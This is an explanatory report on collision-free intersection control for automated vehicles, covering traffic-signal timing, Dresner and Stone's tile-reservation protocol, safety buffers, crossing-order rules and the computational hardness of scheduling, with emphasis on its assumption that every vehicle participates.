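# Collision-free intersection control for fully automated traffic, and why it assumes that every vehicle takes part

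## What is a collision-free intersection controller, and what does it take for granted?

A collision-free intersection controller is a computer system that lets automated vehicles cross an intersection without traffic lights. It reserves space and time inside the intersection for each vehicle so that no two reservations overlap. Researchers have worked on such controllers since the 1990s, mostly in simulation, and often call the field autonomous intersection management. In the best-known design, an approaching car radios a computer at the intersection to propose a crossing time, and the computer accepts or rejects it. If the time is accepted, the car crosses without stopping, while cars from the side street pass just ahead of it and just behind. Nearly all of these designs assume that every vehicle at the intersection takes part.

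### Why paths clash

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), in *Intersection Safety*, calls intersections "planned points of conflict". Vehicles in a lane on an open road travel the same way at similar speeds, but at an intersection their paths cross, and some of the people crossing are on foot or on bicycles. Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020), in *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, cite a US survey from 2005 to 2007 in which intersections accounted for 36% of crashes.

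An ordinary four-way intersection has 32 places where vehicle paths cross (16), merge (8) or split (8), according to FHWA. Cars whose paths split aren't competing for the same spot, so it makes sense to reserve the term conflict point for the 24 places where paths cross or merge. Published totals vary because some counts, such as the one by Zhong and colleagues, include only the 16 crossings. The North Carolina Department of Transportation points out that a conflict point brings a risk of delay as well as a crash, because drivers usually avoid the crash by slowing down or stopping.

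A conflict point is a shared resource, like a stretch of single-track railway. Only one vehicle can use it at a time, so somebody or something has to decide whose turn it is.

### How traffic lights lose time

A traffic light sorts vehicles into groups and gives each group a phase, the part of the light's cycle in which a fixed set of movements has green. Traffic flows smoothly within a phase, but time is wasted between phases because the light has to warn one group to stop and then hold the next group until the last vehicles have cleared the intersection.

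FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, published in 2008 and since replaced by a second edition, gives a standard formula for the length of this change. On a level road it is

$$\text{yellow} = t + \frac{v}{2a}, \qquad \text{red clearance} = \frac{W + L}{v}$$

where *t* is the driver's reaction time (usually 1 second), *v* the approach speed, *a* the braking rate (10 feet per second per second), *W* the width of the intersection and *L* the length of a car (20 feet). The yellow gives a driver time either to stop or to reach the intersection. The red clearance gives a driver who entered late on yellow time to leave it. For traffic approaching a 70-foot-wide intersection at 30 mph, the yellow comes to 3.2 seconds and the red clearance to 2.0.

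Drivers lose a little more time when the light turns green, because they have to react and get moving. The US Highway Capacity Manual puts this start-up loss at 1 to 2 seconds. Li and Prevedouros, in *Detailed Observations of Saturation Headways and Start-Up Lost Times*, timed queues on videotape at a busy Honolulu intersection and found much higher values. Once the queue was moving, the headway, or time between one vehicle and the next passing the same point, averaged 1.90 to 1.98 seconds in the through lane, depending on how much of the queue they counted. A headway of 1.9 seconds means about 1,900 cars an hour in a lane that never stops.

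Suppose the light at that 70-foot intersection has a 60-second cycle and two phases, one for each street. Suppose also that we count only one lane on each street and that nobody turns. Each change of phase loses about 5 seconds, which is 2 seconds of start-up plus the 5.2-second change, minus roughly the first 2 seconds of yellow, which drivers still use. That leaves each street 25 useful seconds of green per cycle.

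The capacity of a lane is the highest arrival rate it can serve before its queue grows without limit. LibreTexts' *Traffic Signals*, an open engineering textbook, calculates it as the nonstop flow times the share of the cycle that is usefully green. Here that is 1,900 × 25/60, or about 790 cars an hour. The two streets together can pass about 1,580 cars an hour, a sixth fewer than the 1,900 that one lane would pass if it never stopped, because time is lost when the signal switches between them.

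Delay is the extra travel time that the intersection causes compared with driving through unhindered. Let one car arrive in each lane every 10 seconds, which is less than half of capacity. If the cars arrive evenly, LibreTexts' formula for the average delay is

$$d = \frac{r^2}{2C(1-\rho)}$$

where *r* is the time without useful green (35 seconds), *C* the cycle length and *ρ* the arrival rate divided by the nonstop flow (0.19). The average delay is 12.6 seconds, the unluckiest driver waits 35, and 72% of cars have to stop.

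Most of that delay would occur even with no other cars on the road. In *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004), Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, calculated the delay for a car that meets no other traffic. If the light is green for a fraction *α* of a cycle of length *P*, then a fraction 1 − *α* of cars arrive on red and wait half of the red on average, so the expected delay is ½(1 − *α*)²*P*. In the example, that is 10.2 seconds, about four-fifths of the total.

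Real lights often do better than this example, which has fixed timings. Many have detectors in the road and can skip a phase when nobody is waiting for it, but they still need changeovers when there is traffic on both streets. A longer cycle means fewer changeovers but longer reds. A 120-second cycle would raise the capacity of each lane to about 870 cars an hour and the average delay to about 22 seconds. The gain in capacity may not occur in practice. FHWA's *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions* advises engineers to stop assuming that long cycles are more efficient, because on roads with turn lanes the flow thins out during a long green as turning cars leave the through lane.

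The same guidance shows how adding a second of clearance to each phase can reduce throughput. In its example, a light has four phases, one movement is congested, and the others already have the shortest green allowed. The four added seconds therefore all come out of the congested movement's green. If that green was 50 seconds, the movement loses about 8% of its throughput.

### From tokens to reservations

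A light needs these margins because it handles drivers in batches, without information about when each one will arrive. A controller that had each car's arrival time to a fraction of a second could send cars through a conflict point one at a time, from alternating directions. Zhong and colleagues compare this to how air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

An early collision-free intersection controller came from computer engineers in German-speaking countries, who were familiar with the locks that stop two programs from using the same memory at once.

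In 1997, Naumann, Tacken and colleagues applied such locks to roads in a conference paper, *Validation and simulation of a decentralized intersection collision avoidance algorithm*. Only one vehicle at a time could be in a critical region of the intersection. Rolf Naumann and R. Rasche developed the idea in several papers. Their system has a token for each potential point of collision. A vehicle collects the tokens for all the points on its path, crosses, and gives them back. There is no central computer, and emergency vehicles get priority.

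In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) criticize the 1997 token system because a car can't reserve a token that is taken now but will soon be free. The car therefore has to slow down even when its path will be clear by the time it arrives. They also found no comparison with ordinary traffic lights and no account of how the system would cope with human drivers, although the 1997 paper says that it can operate in "today's traffic". Dresner and Stone were promoting a rival design, but their point about planning ahead is valid.

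Dresner and Stone's own proposal, from 2004, was to have cars reserve their passage through the intersection. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed and size to an intersection manager, the computer that decides when each vehicle may cross. The manager checks the request against the reservations it has already accepted. If nothing clashes, it grants a reservation, which keeps a given path through the intersection free for that vehicle at that time. Dresner and Stone compare this to booking a hotel room, where the guest doesn't need to know how the hotel allocates its rooms. In the first version, cars couldn't turn and had to hold a constant speed inside the intersection.

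### Who drives the car

An automated vehicle drives itself. A connected vehicle exchanges messages with other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks over radio links known as V2X. A vehicle can be one without the other. A self-driving car may rely entirely on its own cameras and lasers, and a person may drive a car that broadcasts its position. Reservations require a vehicle that is both, called a connected automated vehicle (CAV), because it books by radio and uses automation to keep to the booking. This report assumes that human-driven vehicles send no messages unless stated otherwise.

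The manager determines when a car may enter the intersection and on what conditions, and the car's own computer does the driving. Dresner and Stone considered having one computer steer all the cars by remote control, but rejected it. In 2004 they thought this was already possible, but only with "prohibitively expensive" communication and control equipment. In 2008 they added that one computer couldn't handle all the vehicles in the world, that its failure would be disastrous, and that there is no reason to take control from cars that can drive perfectly well. The first of these 2008 arguments is weak, since a computer at each intersection could drive just the cars nearby, but the other two apply even then.

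Researchers still call this design centralized. Bashiri, Jafarzadeh and Fleming (2018), in *PAIM*, use the word for any scheme in which one unit receives the requests and coordinates the traffic. In a distributed scheme, the vehicles decide among themselves the order in which they cross.

### What the scheme assumes

The 2004 proposal states most of its assumptions openly, and later designs have largely kept them:

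- Every vehicle communicates. The intersection has a radio, and each car can send a request and understand the reply. The manager's bookings contain no trace of a car that sends nothing.
- Every vehicle obeys. A car enters only with a reservation and only on its terms. Dresner and Stone's promise of zero collisions holds "as long as the driving agents follow the protocols correctly".
- Every vehicle can follow a timed path. It reaches the intersection at the agreed moment and speed. At 30 mph a car covers 44 feet a second, so an error of half a second puts it 22 feet out of place, more than its own length.

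The efficiency gains come from the last assumption. Dresner and Stone attribute them directly to a computer's ability to control a car precisely, and they concede that the margins are too small for a human driver. Wider margins would help human drivers but reduce the gains.

Other researchers have doubted whether even automated cars are that precise. Bashiri and colleagues complain that most earlier papers let simulated cars change acceleration instantly and leave out disturbances such as drag. Regnath, Birkner and Steinhorst (2021), in *CISCAV*, criticize some designs for overestimating how predictable each vehicle is. Zhong and colleagues found that none of the studies they surveyed set a deadline for the manager's computer to finish planning, even though real cars keep approaching while it calculates.

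Most physical tests have been at toy scale. Dresner and Stone report that in 2003 Julian Kolodko and Ljubo Vlacic ran a simple version on robots 30 centimetres across, and then on two-seat vehicles with a top speed of 30 km/h. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test with five miniature cars at up to half a metre per second, and notes that such systems have mainly been tried in simulation. In *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026), small cars crossed without signals and without stopping. These tests show that the messages and control software can work together on real hardware, but they can't show how accurately a full-size car arrives at its assigned time on a wet road.

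### One hundred percent of what?

Papers in this field often give results for "100% penetration", where the penetration rate is the share of vehicles that are CAVs. This definition leaves open which vehicles are counted in the total.

Full penetration can mean that every vehicle in the national fleet takes part. Zhong and colleagues write that the transition to it could take decades. By a strict definition, that transition had barely begun in 2022. According to Oregon DOT's *Analysis Procedures Manual Version 2* (2025), a guide for traffic analysts, no vehicle then on sale could both cooperate with others by radio and drive itself in any situation.

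More often it means the traffic at one place, real or simulated. *MIXSim* (2026) varies the CAV share from 0 to 100% of the cars on a simulated grid of streets. The five miniature cars also made up 100% of the traffic where they ran. A fenced-off site could reach 100% now by keeping other vehicles out, regardless of what people drive elsewhere in the country.

Even if most vehicles in the national fleet were CAVs, those near a given intersection on a public road might not all be. Suppose CAVs made up 90% of the fleet and ten vehicles drawn at random from it were near an intersection. The chance that all ten were CAVs would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If CAVs made up 99% of the fleet, the chance would be about 90%, so about one group in ten would still include at least one human driver.

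Neither figure includes people who aren't in vehicles. An intersection where every car is a CAV can still have a crosswalk and a bicycle lane. Dresner and Stone list pedestrians, cyclists and police officers directing traffic among the participants in city traffic, but their protocol lets only vehicles request a reservation.

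## How does a manager let cars cross without traffic lights?

The manager in Dresner and Stone's system divides the ground inside the intersection into small squares and records which car will be on each square at each moment. When a car requests to cross, the manager works out which squares the car would pass over and when, and approves the request only if they are all free at those times. Most of what follows comes from the 2008 version, which repaired several faults in the 2004 original. The scheme is still a common starting point. *LIDSA* (2026), a proposal for intersections without signals, calls the scheme's first-come-first-served rule the basis for many extensions.

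### Requests and replies

Each car is controlled by a program called a driver agent. As the car approaches the intersection, the driver agent estimates the car's arrival time and speed and radios a request to the manager. In *Autonomous Intersection Management*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, Dresner (2009) puts the necessary radio range at up to 200 metres, which a car travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) covers in eight seconds. The car and the manager also need clocks that agree, and Dresner proposes synchronising them through GPS or the standard internet method for computers.

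The 2008 request has 15 fields. Besides the arrival time, speed and size, they give the car's lane and turn, how hard it can accelerate and brake, where its axles are, and how far and how fast its front wheels can turn. The manager needs these to predict where the whole body of the car will be, since a long car turning left passes over different ground from a short one.

There are eight kinds of message:

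| Message | Sender | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Car | Ask for a reservation |
| Change-Request | Car | Ask to swap a reservation for a different one |
| Cancel | Car | Give up a reservation |
| Done | Car | Report that it has crossed |
| Confirm | Manager | Grant a reservation and state its terms |
| Reject | Manager | Refuse a request |
| Acknowledge | Manager | Answer a Cancel or a Done |
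| Emergency-Stop | Manager | Warn of a crash and tell cars to stay out if they can |

A car needs a reservation to enter the intersection, and it has one only after it receives a Confirm message. It treats the lack of a reply as a refusal, so a lost message causes delay but doesn't make the crossing less safe.

A Confirm also sets the car's arrival time, how early or late it may be, its lane, its speed, and a list of accelerations to follow inside the intersection. The manager has to keep the space free for an arrival at any moment within that margin. A Confirm can also be a counter-offer that the car did not request. It takes effect immediately, and a car that won't use it has to cancel. At worst, as Dresner points out, the manager reserves space that no car uses.

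The thesis makes the exchange more flexible. A car can list several proposals in order of preference, and the manager can explain a refusal with one of twelve codes, including one for when all the proposed arrival times are in the past. The thesis also adds messages about the road just beyond the intersection, so that the manager can refuse a car that would have no room to leave.

### Checking the tiles

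The manager considers requests in the order in which they arrive, so Dresner and Stone call its policy first come, first served (FCFS). It works like this:

1. The manager divides the intersection into an *n* × *n* grid of tiles. The number *n* is the granularity.
2. When a request arrives, the manager simulates that one car's crossing, starting from the proposed time and speed. It moves the simulated car forward in small time steps, each a fiftieth of a second in the 2004 experiments.
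3. At every step it lists the tiles under the car and looks up whether another car holds any of them at that moment.
4. If another car holds even one of those tiles at one of those steps, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it enters the new car in the timetable for every tile and step on the list, and sends a Confirm.

In symbols, let *Q* be the set of tile-and-time pairs that the new car needs, and *R* the set that other cars already hold. The manager grants the request exactly when

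$$Q \cap R = \varnothing$$

So no two cars can occupy the same place at the same time. Dresner says this holds only if cars obey the protocol and don't move so fast that an overlap falls between two time steps. The second condition is easy to meet, since a car at 25 metres per second moves only half a metre per step. The first is needed because the timetable is accurate only if every vehicle on the road is in it and follows it.

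### Two cars and four tiles

An example shows how tight the timing is. Dresner and Stone's 2004 simulator had lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 2 metres wide and 4 metres long. With one lane in each direction, the intersection is a 7-metre square, and a 2 × 2 grid divides it into four tiles, each 3.5 metres square. Suppose cars drive on the right, go straight at a constant 12.5 metres per second (28 mph), and have no safety margins.

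A car occupies a tile from the moment its front bumper reaches the tile until its rear bumper leaves, which takes (3.5 + 4)/12.5 = 0.60 seconds. It reaches its second tile 3.5/12.5 = 0.28 seconds after its first.

Car A is heading north and has a reservation to arrive in 7.80 seconds. It will cross the southeast tile and then the northeast one. Car B is heading east and is 100 metres away, so it should arrive in 8.00 seconds. It needs to cross the southwest tile and then the southeast one.

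| | Southwest tile | Southeast tile | Northeast tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, reservation | – | 7.80 to 8.40 | 8.08 to 8.68 |
| Car B, first request | 8.00 to 8.60 | 8.28 to 8.88 | – |
| Car B, successful request | 8.12 to 8.72 | 8.40 to 9.00 | – |

The manager rejects B's first request because both cars would be on the southeast tile from 8.28 to 8.40 seconds, an overlap of six time steps. B slows to 12 metres per second and keeps sending requests. Each second at this speed puts it another half-metre, or 0.04 seconds, behind its original plan. After three seconds it is 1.5 metres, or 0.12 seconds, behind, ignoring the brief periods of braking and speeding up. It then asks to arrive at 8.12 seconds, travelling at 12.5 metres per second again. It would now reach the southeast tile just as A leaves, so the manager accepts.

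If both cars stay in the middle of their lanes, their nearest corners pass about a metre apart. If A were 0.12 seconds late, the corners would touch.

If a human-driven car came from the north, it would cross the northwest and southwest tiles, but the manager's timetable would still show the southwest tile as free until B got there. The manager would send B the same Confirm, and B could hit the other car.

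### Margins for error

No real car arrives exactly on time, so Dresner and Stone added two safety buffers. With a static buffer, the manager treats every car as slightly larger than it is. This guards against sideways drift, but if the buffer is large, cars in neighbouring lanes count as conflicting even though they would never touch. With a time buffer, the manager allows for every car being early or late. This buffer adds space only along the direction of travel, and more of it at higher speeds.

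To test how much traffic the system could carry, Dresner used a static buffer of half a metre and a time buffer of a quarter of a second, and called these values "somewhat arbitrary". At the speed in the example, a car travels about 3 metres in a quarter of a second. With that time buffer alone, B couldn't enter the southeast tile until 8.65 seconds, so it would lose 0.37 seconds instead of 0.12.

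The exits need a larger margin. A fast car can cross safely and then end up right behind a slow one that has just turned into the same lane, with no room to stop. The manager therefore applies a longer time buffer, two seconds in the thesis tests, to the edge tiles along the border of the grid. Such a long buffer on every tile would rule out the close passes that make the system efficient. On the 2 × 2 grid in the example, all four tiles are edge tiles, and B would have to wait until 10.40 seconds to enter the southeast one. On a 24 × 24 grid, only 92 of the 576 tiles (16%) are on the edge.

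To a car's cameras and lasers, a planned close pass looks like an imminent collision. If the car braked for it, it would miss its own reservation and perhaps disrupt another car's. So as Dresner and Stone's driver agent approaches the intersection, it ignores any vehicles it senses inside until it receives an Emergency-Stop message. The scheme depends most heavily on universal participation here, because the car is instructed not to brake for an unexpected vehicle even if it could have sensed it and stopped.

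### Why cars must accelerate inside the intersection

The 2004 rule of constant speed inside the intersection seemed a harmless simplification, but it could bring all the traffic there to a halt.

A car that can't get a reservation slows down. When it gets one, it crosses slowly and holds its tiles for longer. A 4-metre car needs 11/*v* seconds to clear a 7-metre intersection at speed *v*, which is 0.88 seconds at 12.5 metres per second and 11 seconds at 1 metre per second. The next car is more likely to be refused, and slows down even more. In light traffic, the system recovered whenever there was a gap. In heavy traffic, it could deadlock, with cars making reservations so long that they overflowed the computer's memory.

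Cars therefore had to be able to speed up inside the intersection. But if each driver agent chose its own acceleration, the manager would have to keep free all the ground the car might use. Dresner and Stone gave the choice to the manager instead. It first simulates the crossing with the car accelerating as hard as it can up to its maximum speed. If that fails, it tries a constant speed, but only for cars that arrive at more than 10 metres per second (22 mph). If neither works, it rejects the request. A car that starts from rest and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the rate in the 2004 simulator, clears the 7-metre intersection in 2.7 seconds.

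This search is crude, because a request can fail both tests even though a gentler acceleration would have got the car through. Dresner and Stone acknowledge that more complex solutions exist, and defend theirs partly because it never needs more than two simulations per request.

It also requires each car to match the manager's list of accelerations all the way across, rather than just arrive on time. A loaded van that picked up speed more slowly than specified in its request would still be on its last tiles when the next car was due there.

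### Cars that block the car in front

Queues caused another fault. When the first car in a lane can't get a reservation, it slows down. The cars behind it expect to speed up again soon, so they request their own reservations and often get them, taking space that the first car needs. They can't use these reservations because the first car is in the way. Eventually they cancel, and then the same thing can happen again. In early simulations, a lane could stay jammed even after new cars stopped arriving in it.

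An obvious remedy is to refuse every car until the one ahead of it has a reservation. But cars don't report their positions to the manager, and Dresner and Stone add that they might lie if they did. The manager instead estimates a car's distance from two numbers that the car has no reason to falsify:

$$d = v_a\,(t_a - t)$$

where *v*ₐ is the speed at which the car proposes to arrive, *t*ₐ the proposed arrival time and *t* the time now. They call *d* the reservation distance. For each lane the manager keeps a limit, which starts at infinity. It refuses any request from beyond the limit without simulating it. When it simulates a request and has to reject it, it lowers the limit to that request's distance, unless the limit is already lower. When it grants a request, it removes the limit.

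Suppose the first car is 10 metres from the intersection and moving at 5 metres per second. It requests an arrival in 2 seconds, so its reservation distance is 5 × 2 = 10 metres. If the manager rejects the request, the limit becomes 10 metres. A second car, 22 metres from the intersection and also moving at 5 metres per second, requests an arrival in 2.5 seconds, accelerating to 12.5 metres per second. Its reservation distance is 12.5 × 2.5, or about 31 metres, which is over the limit, so the manager refuses it at once.

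The formula puts the second car 9 metres too far back because it assumes that the car travels at its arrival speed the whole way. This error is useful because the cars that caused the trouble were the ones that needed to speed up, and the more a car needs to speed up, the further back the formula puts it. A car stopped at the intersection has a reservation distance of zero, so no car behind it can get in first.

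The method makes queue-jumping rare but doesn't rule it out. The miniature cars in *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* follow a stricter rule. Each incoming lane has a negotiation zone, and a car can start negotiating only when the cars that entered before it have finished. A car that leaves the zone without an agreement triggers a backup mode.

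The car at the front of a lane has to be one that sends messages. A human-driven car there never makes a request, so the manager has no request from it to reject and does not lower the limit. The automated cars stuck behind it can then keep reserving space that they cannot reach.

Two further repairs cut the number of messages. After a rejection, the manager ignores further requests from that car until

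$$t + \min\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{t_a - t}{2}\right)$$

with all times in seconds. A car eight seconds away has to wait half a second before it can try again, and a car 0.4 seconds away waits 0.2. A car standing at the intersection can ask as often as it likes, which gives it the best chance of catching a gap. In the example with four tiles, car B would have sent about 150 requests in three seconds if it had asked at every time step. With the timeout it sends seven.

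The other repair is in the car. A driver agent stuck behind a slower car may keep promising arrival times that it can't meet. Dresner and Stone gave it two modes. In the optimistic one, it assumes that it will arrive as early as physically possible. In the pessimistic one, which it enters after having to cancel a reservation, it assumes that it won't be able to speed up. In moderate traffic this cut the average from 561 messages per car to 6, and from 166 reservations to 1. (Their table has the two rows the wrong way round, but the text makes clear which is which.)

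### How fine should the grid be?

With a granularity of 1, the whole intersection is a single tile and only one car can use it at a time. Even a northbound and a southbound car, whose paths never meet, have to take turns. A 2 × 2 grid fixes that, and one might expect every further increase in *n* to help. Dresner and Stone tested this in 2004 with two lanes in each direction:

| Granularity | Average delay (seconds) | Longest delay (seconds) |
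|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.109 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.131 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 1.81 |

The odd grids did worse than the coarser even grids just before them. When *n* is odd, the middle row of tiles straddles the centre line of the road. Cars travelling in opposite directions in the two inner lanes both overlap that row, so the manager treats them as conflicting even though they would pass each other safely.

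Whether an odd grid causes this problem depends on the width of its tiles. With the car and lane sizes used earlier, cars in opposite directions pass with 1.5 metres between them. If the tiles are narrower than that, the middle row fits into the gap and causes no conflict. An intersection with two lanes in each direction is 14 metres wide, so odd grids should stop causing this problem from 11 × 11 upwards, or from a somewhat finer grid with a static buffer. Accordingly, in 2008 Dresner and Stone warned only about small odd numbers. They generally advised making the grid fine enough that cars whose paths never cross never compete for a tile.

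A finer grid takes more computing because the manager has to look up every tile under the car at each time step of the simulated crossing, and the number of those tiles grows with the square of *n*. On the 7-metre intersection, a car of 2 by 4 metres covers about 94 tiles of a 24 × 24 grid and about 376 of a 48 × 48 grid. The memory for the timetable also grows with the square of *n*.

For cars going straight, Dresner and Stone found that smaller tiles brought little improvement once *n* was more than twice the number of lanes in each direction. Turning cars cut across the rows and gain more from small tiles, so the 2008 simulations with turns used a granularity of 24 for three lanes each way. Small tiles also give less protection against mistakes. A coarse grid happens to reserve some spare ground around each car, but a very fine one reserves little more than the car's own outline, so the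 buffers have to provide any protection.

In their survey, Zhong and colleagues also describe alternatives to reserving tiles. Some systems reserve the whole intersection for one car, some reserve individual conflict points, and some let cars take any path, even through the opposing lanes, as long as they don't collide. The last kind uses the space most fully but needs by far the most computation. More of the surveyed studies reserve conflict points than tiles.

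### Ambulances and the order of crossing

Under plain FCFS, an ambulance gets no special treatment. Dresner and Stone added a field to the reservation request that identifies an emergency vehicle on a call. While one is approaching, the manager grants reservations only to vehicles in the emergency vehicle's lane, including the ordinary cars in front of it, which would otherwise stop and block its way. A real system would need some cryptographic proof of identity, or any car could claim to be an ambulance. Every car ahead of the ambulance would also have to be able to request a reservation.

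"First come, first served" describes the order in which the manager considers requests, and the cars may cross in a different order. Zhong and colleagues describe three cars that send requests one after another. The manager rejects the second car because it conflicts with the first, while the third conflicts with neither and crosses before the second. A rejected car does not keep a place in a queue, so the third car can also reserve space that the second was about to request. In the four-tile example, a southbound car could send a request two seconds after B's first request, reserve the southwest tile, and force B to slow down even more.

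This may not matter much in light traffic, for which *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) describes FCFS as adequate. It is a bigger problem where a quiet street meets a busy one. Au, Shahidi and Stone (2011) point out in *Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management* that cars entering a main street from an alley can wait an excessively long time for a reservation.

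## How should the order of crossing be chosen?

Serving cars in the order their requests arrive is simple and looks fair, but it makes an intersection switch between roads more often than necessary, and every switch takes time. Most designs still use this rule, according to Zhong and colleagues. The next most common rule is to choose the order that works best for the traffic as a whole. The ordering rule is independent of the method of reserving space, so a manager could change the order and keep its timetable of tiles.

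### What arrival order costs

Tachet, Santi and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems*, used queueing theory to model the time lost in switching between roads. In their model, two single-lane roads cross, nobody turns, and cars arrive at random on both. After one car enters the intersection, the next must leave a gap of *T*₁ if it comes from the same road and *T*₂ if it comes from the other. *T*₂ is longer because a car can closely follow another moving the same way, but needs its full stopping distance behind a car that is crossing its path. The difference is about 1.47 seconds, compared with the 5 to 8 seconds lost each time a traffic light switches.

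Suppose cars are queuing on both roads. If they strictly alternate, every gap is *T*₂ and the capacity is 1/*T*₂. If *n* cars from one road go through together and then *n* from the other, each group needs *n* − 1 short gaps and one long one, so

$$\text{capacity} = \frac{n}{(n-1)T_1 + T_2} = \frac{1}{T_1 + (T_2 - T_1)/n}$$

As *n* grows, the time lost to each switch is spread over more cars, and the capacity approaches 1/*T*₁, which is what one road could carry if there were no intersection.

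Arrival order falls between these extremes. If a share *p* of the cars comes from one road, two successive cars come from different roads with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Half of the gaps are long when the roads are equally busy, but only 18% are with a 90/10 split. Arrival order therefore wastes the most where two busy roads meet.

The delays that Tachet and colleagues report make it possible to estimate the gaps. For a queue like this one, the standard formula for the average wait is

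$$W = \frac{\lambda\, E[T^2]}{2\,(1 - \lambda\, E[T])}$$

where *λ* is the arrival rate on both roads together and *E* denotes an average over the gaps. With *T*₁ = 0.97 seconds and *T*₂ = 2.44, it reproduces all three of their average delays for arrival order to within 3%. Those values give the following capacities:

| Order of crossing | Average gap (seconds) | Cars per hour, both roads |
|---|---|---|
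| Strict alternation | 2.44 | 1,480 |
| Arrival order, equally busy roads | 1.71 | 2,110 |
| Groups of 5 | 1.26 | 2,850 |
| Groups of 10 | 1.12 | 3,220 |
| Limit for very large groups | 0.97 | 3,710 |

Tachet and colleagues put the limit at about twice the capacity of a fixed-time traffic light, which implies that the light handles roughly 1,850 cars an hour. Strict alternation would handle fewer cars than the light. Arrival order handles only slightly more than the light, even with radio messages and precise driving.

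### Growing the groups with the traffic

Large groups also cause delay, because cars on one road have to wait while the other road's group goes through. Tachet and colleagues therefore designed a rule, BATCH, that forms groups only when there is already a delay. The manager pools the requests that fall within an interval equal to the delay the first car in line will face, then sends through the cars on that car's road before those on the other. If the first car faces no delay, the batch contains one car and the rule is the same as arrival order, which they call FAIR. A cap on batch size keeps cars on a busy road from shutting out those on a quiet one.

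They compared the average delay under both rules with that of a fixed-time light (FIXED):

| Arrivals per second | FIXED (seconds) | FAIR (seconds) | BATCH (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.45 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 10.13 | 2.12 | 1.63 |
| 0.49 | 99.76 | 5.06 | 2.57 |

The last row makes the new rules look better than they would in ordinary conditions. At 0.49 arrivals a second, or 1,764 an hour, the light is within about 5% of its capacity, and the delay at any intersection rises sharply near capacity. The top row is a better guide to ordinary conditions. There, almost all of the saving comes from removing the light, and batching saves another tenth of a second.

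Batching also makes delays more predictable. At the highest arrival rate, the standard deviation of the delay was 87 seconds for the traffic light, a little over 5 for FAIR and under 2 for BATCH. Some cars wait longer because the manager moves them behind others, but on average the shorter queue saves more time than the reordering adds. Tachet and colleagues link this to a "slower-is-faster" effect known from crowds and production lines.

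These results are theoretical and cover only one crossing of two lanes, and the traffic light used for comparison can't react to traffic. The formulas also assume that cars can safely enter 0.97 seconds apart, about half the headway that Li and Prevedouros measured among human drivers in Honolulu.

### Scheduling every conflict point

At a real intersection, with turns and several lanes, letting a group from one road cross together isn't always the best choice. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2012) gives a simple example in which one car's path conflicts with those of many others, but the others' paths don't conflict with each other. If that car asks first, all the others have to wait for it, whereas only that car waits if it asks last.

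A manager can find such improvements by treating the whole timetable as one optimisation problem. Let *t*ᵢ(*c*) be the time when car *i* reaches conflict point *c*, *e*ᵢ(*c*) the earliest time it could get there, and *h*ᵢ(*c*) how long it keeps the point occupied, including a safety gap. A typical version of the problem is to minimise the total delay

$$\min \sum_i \big(t_i(c_i) - e_i(c_i)\big)$$

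where *c*ᵢ is the last conflict point on car *i*'s path. No car may arrive before its earliest time, cars in one lane must stay in order, and for every two cars *i* and *j* that share a point *c*,

$$t_j(c) \ge t_i(c) + h_i(c) - M(1 - z_{ij})$$

$$t_i(c) \ge t_j(c) + h_j(c) - M z_{ij}$$

Here *M* is a very large number and *z*ᵢⱼ is either 0 or 1. If *z*ᵢⱼ is 1, the first line makes car *j* wait until car *i* has cleared the point, and the second line has no effect because *M* is large enough that it always holds. If *z*ᵢⱼ is 0, car *i* waits for car *j*. Engineers call this a mixed-integer program because the times can take any value, but the variables that decide which car goes first must be 0 or 1.

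Dresner and Stone's protocol leaves little room for such planning, because the manager usually responds to a car's request before it receives the next ones. Michael Levin and David Rey changed this in 2017 with AIM*, a design in which the manager assigns each car its crossing instead of responding to its request. Zhong and colleagues class Levin and Rey's work among the designs that reserve conflict points and seek the best result for the system.

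That result can be bad for individuals. If the manager solves the problem again whenever new cars appear, and minimises total delay each time, it may keep delaying the lone car from the alley. To prevent this, the program needs a limit on waiting or a weight that rises with the time already waited.

### Why the best order is hard to compute

The number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of cars. If twenty cars are split evenly among four lanes and can't overtake, they can cross a single shared point in about 11.7 billion orders. A good solver doesn't try them all, but there are theoretical reasons to doubt that it can always avoid a lot of computation.

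Colombo and Del Vecchio (2012), in *Efficient Algorithms for Collision Avoidance at Intersections*, treat the traffic problem as a factory scheduling problem in which the intersection is a machine and each car is a job. A job can't start before the car could arrive at full acceleration. It also can't start later than the car would arrive under full braking, because a car that is too close to stop will enter whether or not there is room. The job lasts as long as the car occupies the intersection. The cars can avoid a collision if and only if the machine can process all the jobs one at a time, starting each within its limits.

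Scheduling theorists had already shown that this kind of problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately, or polynomially, with the number of jobs, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Colombo and Del Vecchio proved that checking whether approaching cars can still avoid a crash is just as hard. In the worst case, then, it is hard even to tell whether a safe order exists, let alone to find the most efficient one.

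They got around this with an approximate check that has a proven bound on its error and whose computing time grows only polynomially. They used it in a supervisor, a program that monitors the vehicles and overrides them when necessary. Because the check is approximate, the supervisor has to err on the side of caution, so it sometimes overrides cars that would have crossed safely without it.

*Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling* (2015), a follow-up that Del Vecchio co-wrote, returned to the exact check and extended it to intersections with several conflict areas. Each area is treated as a machine, and each car must visit its machines in a fixed order, which schedulers call a job shop. This problem is also NP-hard, and a supervisor usually has to repeat the check every 100 milliseconds, so the follow-up formulated it as a mixed-integer program and used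 a commercial solver.

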